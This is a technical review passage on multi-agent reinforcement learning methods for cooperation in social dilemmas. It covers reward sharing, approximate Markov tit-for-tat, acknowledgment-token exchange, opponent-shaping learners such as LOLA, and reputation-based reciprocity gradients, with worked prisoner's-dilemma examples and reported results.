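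They tested the mechanism in two repeated two-player games, a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, and two traffic games with ten agents. It usually left agents with less to gain by lying, disobeying or opting out than methods that only maximise total welfare. Welfare was somewhat lower in the two-player games and sometimes higher in the traffic games.

These are mostly coordination problems, in which agents want to take different roads or settle on the same plan. The mechanism recommends policies that depend only on the current state, and a repeated two-player game has no state that changes from round to round. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player following such a policy could not respond to a defection, so a self-interested partner would follow only advice to defect.

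## Building concern for others or a reciprocal rule into agents

Mediators, agreements and contracts all need something outside the agents to enforce them, and somebody has to decide in advance what the agents can commit to. The second proposal changes the agents themselves, so it needs no enforcement. An agent takes its disposition into every game and to every partner, including partners that have agreed to nothing. The proposal can also work where nobody could write an agreement. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, points out that a contract over actions may be difficult to define when cooperation takes a long sequence of steps. Contracts also leave some cases uncovered, and an agent that cares about others may still behave well in those cases.

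Researchers have tried three designs. Reward sharing makes an agent's reward depend partly on other agents' rewards. A reciprocity heuristic makes an agent treat others as they treat it. In token exchange, agents send each other extra rewards while they learn. In all three designs, a selfish partner could exploit an agent built to cooperate. How much this matters depends on whether the agent stops cooperating when its partner does.

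### A share in the partner's reward

Suppose that agent $i$ learns from a mixture of its own reward and its partner's:

$$\tilde r_i=(1-w)\,r_i+w\,r_j .$$

In the prisoner's dilemma of Ivanov and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 5 and raises its partner's by 7, so it changes the mixed reward by $-5(1-w)+7w$, or $12w-5$. Cooperation is dominant when $w$ is above 5/12, about 0.42. At $w=5/12$, the partner's reward counts 5/7 as much as the agent's own, which is the familiar ratio of the agent's loss from cooperating to its partner's gain.

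Larger groups need more concern for others. In a public goods game with $N$ agents and multiplier $n$, contributing is dominant when the weight $w$ on the average reward of the other agents exceeds $1-n/N$. With a multiplier of 2, this threshold is 1/3 for three agents and 0.8 for ten.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma weight the two rewards equally, both cooperate. If only one does and the other is selfish and defects, the sharing agent gets a mixed reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating at a loss of 5 per round. Reward sharing at this strength produces unconditional cooperation, which a selfish partner can exploit.

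In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained agents to play a game called Coins. Two players move around a five-by-five grid and earn 1 point for every coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to take only their own coins. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner took coins of both colours.

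Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, point out two more practical problems. An agent rewarded for the group's results gets credit for other agents' work, so it can become lazy. And agents in the real world often can't see each other's rewards.

### Training with uncertain friends

Baker uses reward sharing only as a training environment. The agents practise with many different mixtures of rewards, and the test is how they behave when each cares only about its own. An episode of training goes like this:

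1. The environment divides the agents into random groups, some of which contain a single agent.
2. Within each group, it draws random weights $T_{ij}$ for how much agent $j$'s reward counts for agent $i$, and scales them so that each agent's weights add up to 1.
3. Each agent gets its own noisy reading of these weights. The environment draws the amount of noise separately for each agent and each relationship, and tells the agent how noisy its reading is.
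4. The agents play the game and learn from the mixed rewards $\sum_j T_{ij}r_j$.

The noise is meant to make agents pay attention to each other. An agent with a poor reading doesn't know whether its partner is a friend, but the partner may know. The partner's behavior is then the agent's best source of information, so the agent has a reason to cooperate with partners who cooperate and defect against those who defect.

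The random weights also ensure that there is some cooperation to respond to. In Baker's repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets −2. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does when the weight on the partner's payoff is above 1/3. This happens in about three episodes out of eight, because two agents share a group in half of the episodes and the weight exceeds 1/3 in three-quarters of those. Selfish learners quickly stop meeting cooperative partners, because they all end up defecting.

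For the test, Baker told the agents that they had no stake in each other's rewards and removed the noise. Agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Those trained with random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they had learned to reciprocate and not just to cooperate unconditionally.

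Whether the agents became reciprocal depended on how they were trained. When both agents received the same reading and the same noise, they never became reciprocal and ended up always defecting. When their readings differed but had the same amount of noise, they cooperated but often kept cooperating with a constant defector. Training with equally shared rewards and no noise never produced reciprocity. It also helped greatly to have agents sometimes play against earlier versions of themselves, which gave them more varied partners.

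These agents can resist a selfish partner to some extent, but the evidence is limited. In the comparison of equal and unequal sharing, Baker counted an agent as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against the constant defector over ten rounds, whereas tit-for-tat would defect nine more times. The opponents in these tests followed fixed strategies, so the results don't show how much a learner could gain by adapting to the agents. The agents also didn't keep learning from their own rewards after training, which might have taught them to defect again.

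### Reputation and teams

Baker's agents also learned to respond to how a partner had treated others. In a three-agent version, two randomly chosen agents played each round while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round, when it met a partner it had never played. It usually defected if that partner had always defected and cooperated if the partner had always cooperated. Agents trained without noise never learned this. In a harder test, an agent watched an old cooperative partner and a defector play each other, then had to tell them apart. Agents cooperated more with the old partner, by up to 60% in some runs, but made many mistakes.

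In a five-player game called Prisoner's Buddy, each agent chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents who choose each other earn 2 each. If an agent chooses one that does not choose it back, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted the whole episode, although a third agent can always try to tempt one of them away.

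This kind of reciprocity does not always benefit everyone. In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive. Agents trained with random preferences earned more and died less often overall than selfish ones, but a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had teamed up and mostly shut it out. Agents trained with random preferences also learned slowly, with 1,000 rounds of training taking about 3.8 million episodes.

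Baker's agents also did well in two larger games, Cleanup and Harvest (in which agents must pick apples without exhausting them), earning total reward comparable to that of earlier methods. But the noise made no difference in these games. Since reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma had depended on the noise, the agents here may have learned to cooperate regardless of what others did.

### Switching between two trained policies

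A designer who wants a reciprocal agent can also write the rule directly. Tit-for-tat is easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma, where each move is labelled. In Coins, no single action is called "defect", and the agent has to work out whether a sequence of steps across the grid amounts to one. Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, has five steps:

1. Before the game, train one pair of policies on the sum of both players' rewards and another pair on each player's own reward. The first pair defines cooperation and the second defines defection.
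2. Start with the cooperative policy.
3. After each of the partner's actions, estimate how much the partner gained by not doing what the cooperative policy would have done. In symbols, this is $D=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a^C)$, where $Q$ is the partner's expected return if both cooperate afterwards, $a$ is its actual action and $a^C$ is the cooperative one.
4. Keep a running total of these gains. When it passes a threshold, switch to the defecting policy for $k$ steps, with $k$ just large enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
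5. Set the total back to zero and return to cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner that defects against a cooperator gains 5. Each round of mutual defection gives it 2 less than mutual cooperation would, so three rounds of punishment outweigh the gain. An agent using this rule returns to cooperation after a fixed time whatever the partner does, whereas one using ordinary tit-for-tat waits for the partner to cooperate first. This makes cooperation easier to restore but lets a permanent defector exploit the agent again after each punishment.

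Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that with perfect estimates, and if losing cooperation is costly enough, a partner that knows the rule does best to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating. In practice the agent estimates gains by simulating the rest of the game many times, once with the partner's actual action and once with the cooperative one. These are the results in Coins:

| | Score when playing itself | Score against a defector, compared with a defector's | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
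|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| **Always defect** | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The rule kept most of the benefit of cooperation and cut the loss to a defector from 58 to 16. Most importantly, it made cooperating more profitable for the partner than defecting. A harsher rule switched to defection forever as soon as the partner did anything other than the expected cooperative action. It scored 2 against itself, no better than constant defection, because two separately trained cooperators don't always move in the same way. Judging actions by their value to the partner avoids this problem because different routes to the same coin have the same value.

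These scores come from games against fixed opponents. In a stronger test, the researchers froze an agent that used the rule and trained a selfish learner against it from scratch. The learner was free to find any way of cheating, but it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish agents would have. This is good evidence that the objection about exploitation is much weaker against a conditional rule, at least in this game. Someone who cares only about their own agent's score can therefore have a reason to give it the rule.

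However, the method requires an accurate simulation of the game, access to the partner's actions, and knowledge of the partner's rewards during training. It was designed for two players and assumes that the best cooperative policies are all compatible with one another. But in Cleanup, the best outcome has some agents cleaning while others eat, and Eccles and colleagues point out that a policy trained on total reward doesn't determine which agents should clean and which should eat.

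### Judging a partner by one's own results

Peysakhovich and Lerer later removed the need to watch the partner. Their agent uses the same two trained policies but decides between them by looking at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while the average is above

$$\tau=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC}+\alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

and defects otherwise. Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the average reward it would get if both players cooperated, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it would get by cooperating with a constant defector, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is.

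With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is 1.3. A cooperating agent whose partner defects in a fraction $f$ of rounds earns $2-7f$ on average, so it tolerates defection in up to a tenth of rounds. This tolerance is useful when rewards are noisy, because otherwise bad luck would set off a long run of defection.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees for long games in which average rewards don't depend on the starting state. A partner that always cooperates gets the full reward for mutual cooperation, and a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold gets no more than the reward for mutual defection. But a partner can still exploit the agent without pushing its average below the threshold. By defecting in just under a tenth of the rounds, the partner earns almost 2.5 on average instead of 2, while the agent keeps cooperating and earns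 about 1.3. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the agent quicker to punish an innocent partner.

The rule was tested in Fishery, where two agents on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 if caught, but if left alone it swims across the lake and matures, becoming worth 3 to the other agent. Cooperating therefore means leaving young fish alone. An agent that sees fewer mature fish than it expected can't tell what its partner did, but it can tell that its reward is too low. An agent using the rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit it.

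Bad luck remains the main weakness. The experiments used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2. In a riskier version, the opponent loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2.

| | Pong: score against a defector, compared with a defector's | Pong: partner's gain from cooperating | Risky Pong: score against a defector, compared with a defector's | Risky Pong: partner's gain from cooperating |
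|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | −18.4 | −12.3 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| **Judge by own results** | −4.6 | 3.3 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did about as well as approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which simulates the future. In the risky version, with games of 1,000 steps, the simpler rule often took too long to notice a defector, and partners gained by defecting against it. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoided this problem because it judges an action by its expected consequences when the partner takes it. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend trying to combine the two kinds of evidence in one agent.

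### Matching another agent's niceness

Both rules switch between full cooperation and full defection. Eccles and colleagues wanted agents that could return any degree of kindness and learn how to do so during play. They trained two kinds of agent together. An innovator learns only from its own reward. An imitator learns from its own reward plus a bonus for treating others as well as the innovator does, which it calculates in four steps:

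1. It learns to predict its own future return, first from the innovator's situation alone ($V$) and then from the innovator's situation and action together ($Q$).
2. It calls $Q-V$ the niceness of the action. This is how much better off the imitator expects to be because the innovator chose that action.
3. It adds up the niceness of the innovator's actions, $N_{\text{inv}}$, giving less weight to older ones. Then it uses the same predictions to rate its own actions, $N_{\text{im}}$.
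4. It receives the extra reward $-(N_{\text{im}}-N_{\text{inv}})^2$, which is highest when the two totals match.

For comparison, the researchers also built imitators with a hand-written measure of niceness, such as how much waste an agent had removed from the river in Cleanup. The learned measure gave sensible values in Coins, with an average of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 for taking one's own.

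In Cleanup, one innovator and four imitators cleaned far more and earned far more total reward than five selfish agents. The innovator regularly went to clean the river, and several imitators followed. In Harvest, all the agents first got better at picking apples and exhausted the supply, then recovered as the imitators learned which behaviour was sustainable. The imitators with a hand-written measure recovered sooner and did better.

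The effect came from matching the niceness of the innovator's actions, since copying the actions alone worked no better than selfishness. The selfish innovator contributed because the imitators would soon stop if it did. When several copies of a trained innovator continued learning without imitators, cleaning and total reward fell quickly. Learning to cooperate with reciprocators had not made the agents cooperative in general, so a test of frozen agents such as Baker's can't show that their cooperation would last under further selfish training.

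The group was able to cope with one selfish agent, the innovator. But each experiment with imitators had only one innovator, and groups with several selfish agents could be harder to influence. The method also requires imitators to observe the innovator's situation and actions, and it doesn't work in games where the agents have different roles. In Coins, it produced much less cooperation than approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which achieved near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues think this is because a switch to outright defection is a clearer signal to a learner than a gradual change in niceness.

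### Tokens of acknowledgment

Instead of giving one agent a reason to reciprocate, token exchange lets agents change what the others learn from. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, introduced a method called MATE, which adds two rounds of messages after every step of the game:

1. Each agent checks whether things are going at least as well as its critic expected, which means that the $\delta$ of actor-critic training is not negative. If so, it sends each neighbour a token worth $x$.
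2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check. If things are now going at least as well as expected, it replies with $+x$. If not, it replies with $-x$.
3. Each agent learns from its reward in the game, plus the largest token it received, plus the lowest reply.

Using the lowest reply means that high replies from other neighbours can't offset a low reply from one. The tokens exist only in training and, unlike the payments in a contract, don't change any agent's reward in the game, including the sender's.

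In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each get a token and a favourable reply, so they learn from $2+2x$. If one defects, it sends a token and its victim rejects it. The defector then learns from $7-x$ and the victim from $-5+x$. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* gives the general condition under which this makes cooperation the better choice, and with these payoffs the token has to be worth at least 5. With a token of 6, the agents learn from these rewards:

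| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 14, 14 | 1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A token between 5/3 and 5 would stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator but would not make it cooperate with a defector, so mutual defection would remain an equilibrium. If the token is too large, however, an agent may be able to buy its victims' approval.

*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the work, tested MATE with a token of 1, exactly the minimum for the prisoner's dilemma it used, and the agents cooperated. MATE also got the highest total reward in Coins with two and four agents. In Harvest, it did no better than ordinary selfish learning with six agents, but with twelve it kept cooperation stable while selfish learners became more aggressive over time. Without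 the check on future prospects, agents compared the latest reward only with their past average and ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Removing the fixed token

The right token depends on the game's payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by ten would raise the minimum token from 5 to 50 without changing the dilemma. *MEDIATE* (2024) extends MATE and aims to remove the need to set the token in advance. Fixed tokens are still in use, for example in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026).

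DRIVE, the method in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replaces the token with the agents' actual rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If there are several neighbours, the lowest difference counts.

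Suppose one agent in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector sends 7, and the cooperator, whose average is −5, replies with −12. The defector then learns from $7-12=-5$ and the cooperator from $-5+12=7$. The exchange swaps their rewards, so cooperation is dominant whatever the size of the payoffs.

With unchanged payoffs, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well. When the scale of the rewards changed gradually during training, DRIVE recovered from brief drops, while MATE's cooperation deteriorated in every case but one, sometimes falling below that of selfish learners.

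### When one agent ignores the replies

Both exchange methods assume that agents learn from the penalties they receive, but a selfish agent has no reason to do so. Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent breaks the rules in various ways. In Coins with four agents, total reward fell but stayed above that of selfish learners, and it fell most when the agent took no part in the exchange. In Harvest with twelve agents, total reward did not fall. These tests measured how the group did, but not whether the agent that broke the rules benefited.

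The prisoner's dilemma suggests that a defector can exploit the exchange of messages. If the defector stays out of the exchange entirely, its victim learns from the true reward of −5 and soon defects too. The defector does better by sending its messages and ignoring the replies. Under MATE with a token of 6, the victim then learns from a reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating. Under DRIVE, the victim learns from a reward of 7. In both cases the victim actually gets −5 while the defector keeps 7, so messages meant to make cooperation safe lead the victim to keep cooperating while it is exploited.

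*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* acknowledges that DRIVE depends on truthful communication and that false replies could penalise agents that have done nothing wrong. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is safer in this respect because the agent estimates for itself what its partner has gained and punishes the partner in the game, where the partner can't ignore the loss.

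## Learning to reciprocate in the unchanged game

The third proposal changes how the agents learn but leaves the game and their rewards unchanged. It requires no mediator, enforced contract or stake in a partner's reward. Reciprocity must therefore increase an agent's own reward, and ordinary learning methods overlook most of that benefit.

### What an ordinary policy gradient misses

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 5 and gives its partner 7. Suppose that the first agent cooperates with probability $p$ after its partner cooperated and with probability $q$ after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. In a long game, their average rewards per round are

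$$V_1 = 7y-5\,[\,q+(p-q)y\,],\qquad V_2 = 7\,[\,q+(p-q)y\,]-5y .$$

An ordinary policy gradient changes $p$ and $q$ in the direction that raises $V_1$ while holding the partner's policy fixed. The slope of $V_1$ is $-5y$ for $p$ and $-5(1-y)$ for $q$. Neither slope is ever positive, so the agent learns to cooperate less after either move. With $y$ fixed, rewarding a cooperative partner only lowers $V_1$.

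The partner is also learning, however. Its reward changes by $7(p-q)-5$ per unit increase in $y$, so, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, it learns to cooperate more only if the first agent's degree of reciprocity is above 5/7. The first agent can therefore change what its partner learns by changing $p$ and $q$. An ordinary policy gradient accounts for how the partner's present strategy reacts to particular moves, and it would find cooperation against a partner that already played tit-for-tat. But it leaves out how changing $p$ and $q$ affects the partner's future strategy.

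### Shaping the partner's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, put this effect into the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, was the first form of opponent shaping. It judges an agent's policy by how well it would do after the partner's next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, a partner that follows its own gradient with learning rate $\eta$ moves by $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$. The LOLA agent tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$. For small steps, it changes its parameters in the direction

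$$\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1+\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy, multiplied by how much the agent's own policy affects the partner's next update.

In the example, the first agent gains $7-5(p-q)$ per unit increase in $y$. Raising $p$ by one unit adds 7 to the partner's slope, and raising $q$ subtracts 7. The two directions become

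$$p:\; -5y+7\eta\,[7-5(p-q)],\qquad q:\; -5(1-y)-7\eta\,[7-5(p-q)].$$

The expression in square brackets is always at least 2, so the extra term always pushes $p$ up and $q$ down, towards tit-for-tat. Whether it outweighs the ordinary term depends on $\eta$. An agent with no reciprocity, facing a partner that cooperates half the time, starts to raise $p$ once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.05. A pair stays at full reciprocity and full cooperation only if $\eta$ exceeds about 0.36.

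Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When the agents had to estimate the derivatives from sampled games, those figures fell to −1.17 and 66%. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

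A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt the rule, as the average rewards show when each agent can use either kind of learning:

| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns ordinarily** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

LOLA is the better choice in both columns, so choosing between these two learning rules is not a social dilemma. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that anticipates its partner's LOLA step. Against a LOLA agent it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA would have earned. They had no proof that LOLA is safe from exploitation, and they expected that an adversary using a broader search than gradient steps might be able to exploit it.

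### Which assumptions later methods removed

LOLA requires the partner's parameters, learning rule and step size. Foerster and colleagues removed the need for the parameters by having each agent estimate the partner's policy from its past behaviour, but this worked less well. In Coins, the share of collected coins that were the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate play.

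The assumption about the learning rule is harder to drop, because two LOLA agents violate it whenever they play each other. Each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA can also push a pair of agents away from a stable point where ordinary learners would have stayed. COLA tries to make the two agents' expectations of each other consistent. An earlier method, SOS, combines LOLA with a more stable rule called look-ahead and, according to *LOQA* (2024), has strong convergence guarantees.

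*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), known as POLA, addresses a different weakness of LOLA. A LOLA step depends on a neural network's parameters, so two networks that behave identically but have different parameters can learn differently. POLA replaces the plain gradient step with one that balances the expected gain against how much the policy's behaviour would change. Agents with the same behaviour should then learn in the same way, even if their parameters differ.

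A second family of methods treats a long series of games, during which the partner updates its policy many times, as a single game, and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the whole series. The agent learns by trial and error how its conduct changes what the partner does later, so it doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning. The drawback, as Weis and colleagues point out, is that the designer has to divide the agents into naive learners that update often and "meta-learners" that update slowly. Researchers have recently applied both families to language models.

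### How extortion can end in cooperation

To explain why agents trying to manipulate each other would end up cooperating, Weis and colleagues adopt an explanation from the 2024 work on learning-aware policy gradients. It starts with extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always defects gets 0, while one that always cooperates gets $7\times0.8-5=0.6$, so a learner will drift towards full cooperation. The first agent, an extortioner, then earns $7-5\times0.8=3$. Mutual cooperation would give each agent only 2, so extortion is a better strategy than fairness against a naive learner.

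When two such agents meet, each can earn more by cooperating more, because both have a degree of reciprocity of 0.8, which is above 5/7. By trying to extort each other, they create an incentive to cooperate that two naive learners do not. On this account, a population needs both naive learners, which make extortion worth learning, and extortioners, whose encounters with each other turn extortion into cooperation.

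### Training against varied partners

Weis and colleagues argue that all this can happen without a special shaping mechanism. Their agents are recurrent neural networks that take in the whole history of a game. Such a network can adjust its behaviour during a game without changing its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. The same agent can therefore be a naive learner within a game and a shaper of other agents from one game to the next.

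The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy, without being told which. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Some of these strategies happened to reciprocate, but on average they were no more likely to cooperate after their partner cooperated than after it defected, so the experiment did not supply a reciprocal population.

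Weis and colleagues trained some agents with ordinary actor-critic training and others with a method in which a network learns to predict how games unfold, including the agent's own moves. The agent uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that turn out better. Over ten runs, agents trained by either method converged to cooperation with each other. Partway through training, they already treated partners differently, often defecting once they recognised a fixed strategy that was not similar to tit-for-tat.

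The agents ended in mutual defection, as ordinary learners usually do, when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or told the agents at the start who their partner was. An agent that knows who its partner is doesn't need to work out from the partner's moves how to respond, so the partner has less influence over it.

They also tested the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best response to each of them within a single game.
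2. Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a newcomer against it, and the newcomer learned extortion. The newcomer earned about 0.9 per round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with actor-critic training, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
3. Two extortioners then trained against each other. Pairs using the predictive method moved to cooperation. Actor-critic pairs did so at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

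The second step suggests a risk in deploying an agent that adapts to its partners but has stopped training, since a partner that keeps learning may exploit it. The third suggests that the route from extortion to cooperation is less secure than the main result implies. Weis and colleagues call their approach scalable, but their evidence comes from one two-player game with two possible moves.

### Reciprocity through reputation

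Everything so far depends on the same two agents meeting again. If they rarely do, an agent can still reciprocate by helping those who have helped others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and it needs some record of how each agent has behaved.

If that record rates agents good for helping and bad for refusing, it unfairly gives a bad rating to an agent that refuses to help a known defector. Better rules also take the recipient's standing into account. Under a rule called Simple Standing, an agent gets a bad rating only for refusing to help someone in good standing. Stern Judging adds a bad rating for helping someone in bad standing. Both are among the eight rules that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in the 2000s as able to keep cooperation stable.

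Learning agents have struggled to arrive at such a system by themselves, because they have to learn both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier attempts. In 2021, Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues gave learners public reputation labels, but cooperation arose only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies, or an extra reward for playing a strategy that does well against a copy of itself. In 2025, Tianyu Ren and colleagues made each agent's reward depend on its own reputation. Lin and colleagues object that this assumes a good reputation is worth having, which is the claim at issue.

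### Tracing a good deed through the group

Lin and colleagues use a donation game. At each step, a donor and a recipient are picked. The donor sees the recipient's reputation and gives an amount $a$ between 0 and 1, which lowers the donor's payoff by $ca$ and raises the recipient's by $ba$. The recipient then publishes a rating of the donor, also between 0 and 1, which is added to the donor's record. The learning agent is trained only to maximize its own reward, with no signal that a high rating is good.

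A donation can bring a reward only by a roundabout path. It affects the recipient's rating, the rating affects the agent's reputation, and the reputation affects what some later donor gives. If agent $i$ gives $a$, receives the rating $\sigma$, and so has reputation $s^i$ when it meets donor $k$, the effect on its reward at that meeting is

$$b\cdot\frac{\partial \pi^k}{\partial s^i}\cdot\frac{\partial s^i}{\partial \sigma}\cdot\frac{\partial \sigma}{\partial a},$$

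where $\pi^k$ is the amount that $k$ gives. Suppose that $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 1, that ratings equal donations, that a reputation is the average of ten ratings, and that later donors give an amount equal to the recipient's reputation. The product is then $10\times1\times0.1\times1=1$. One later donation just repays the cost of giving, and any further ones are profit.

The effects don't stop there. If $k$ gives less because $i$ has a poor reputation, $k$'s own rating may suffer, which changes how others treat $k$, and so on through the group. Lin and colleagues call the task of accounting for all these paths the influence attribution problem. They express the total effect of one agent's reputation on another's as

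$$\frac{ds^j}{ds^i}=\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial s^i}+\sum_{k\neq i,j}\frac{\partial s^j}{\partial s^k}\cdot\frac{ds^k}{ds^i}.$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the sum adds the effect of every path through a third agent. If a program records a whole episode as a single calculation, backpropagation can compute the complete derivative without anyone listing the paths.

That calculation includes the other agents' rules for giving and rating, which the learner can't see, so it fits a small network to each rule using only the donations and ratings it has observed. It then replays the recorded sequence of meetings with these models in place of the other agents, and improves its own policies by differentiating through the simulation.

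The reciprocity gradient differentiates through the way others already behave, whereas LOLA differentiates through a partner's learning step. If the others never learn, LOLA's extra term is zero.

### The result, and what produced it

In the main experiment, the learner shares the game with two agents whose rules never change. The defector never gives, and the cooperator gives generously when its own reputation and the recipient's are both high. The learner therefore has to earn a good reputation and keep up the cooperator's by rating it well. With $b=10$ and $c=1$, the reference for full cooperation is 2.25 per interaction, which is the learner's average payoff if it and the cooperator always give to each other and it gives nothing to the defector. A learner that gave fully to both agents could earn at most 2.0.

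Lin and colleagues compared their method with three standard actor-critic methods (DPG, DDPG and TD3), which estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards:

| | Same agents can meet repeatedly | Each agent gives to each other agent once |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocity gradient** | 2.225 (99%) | 1.81 (80%) |
| **DPG** | 1.81 (80%) | 1.55 (69%) |
| **DDPG** | 1.55 (69%) | 1.47 (66%) |
| **TD3** | 1.54 (69%) | 1.38 (62%) |

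In all 20 runs with repeated meetings, the reciprocity gradient found policies that responded to circumstances. The learner gave to agents with good reputations and withheld from those with bad ones, and its ratings distinguished generous donors from stingy ones. In all ten of their runs, the other methods settled on constant outputs and treated every partner the same. The main text describes that constant as almost no giving, but the detailed results describe it as steady giving, so it's unclear which behavior the methods learned.

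Reputation only partly replaced repeated interaction. When each agent gave to each of the others only once, the learner still usually gave selectively, but its ratings became constant in every run. An honest rating helps the rater mainly when it meets the same agent again, and the part of the gradient that trains the ratings shrank to a fifth.

Results in other tests were more mixed. In seven of ten runs against two agents that follow Stern Judging, the learner found a selective rule for giving, but only after it had seen enough of the others' behaviour during an opening phase of random play. In larger groups of 5 to 30 agents, it earned between 1.90 and 2.32 when about half of the others were conditional cooperators, but less than 1 when only about a fifth were.

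These experiments show one learner's best response to a population that already reciprocates. The researchers wrote the cooperator's rule and the rule both fixed agents use to rate others, so a good reputation was valuable before the learner joined. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that they set out to study this case. It is easier than the one Anastassacos and colleagues faced, where the learners themselves had to make reputation valuable.

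A best response is also not always cooperative. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the payoff is 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator, the learner averaged 3.62 against two Stern Judging agents. It beat the mutual cooperation payoff by learning to exploit partners in good standing.

### What learning needs and what commitment needs

A mediator can produce cooperation in a single round between strangers, but LOLA can't. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, nothing in an agent's policy alters what its partner learns, so LOLA's extra term vanishes. Learned reciprocity needs a future in which others can return an agent's good treatment, either the same partner in repeated meetings or later partners who can see and care about the agent's reputation.

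Learning to reciprocate in the unchanged game also tends to take a lot of practice. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, each predictive model started with 200,000 recorded games and added 20,000 in each of 30 phases, for a total of 800,000 games of 100 rounds each. Their actor-critic agents had not converged after 70,000 training iterations. By Lin and colleagues' count, the reciprocity gradient took only 1,000 episodes of real play, because the learner did most of its practice in simulation. How well this works depends on how accurately the learner models the other agents.

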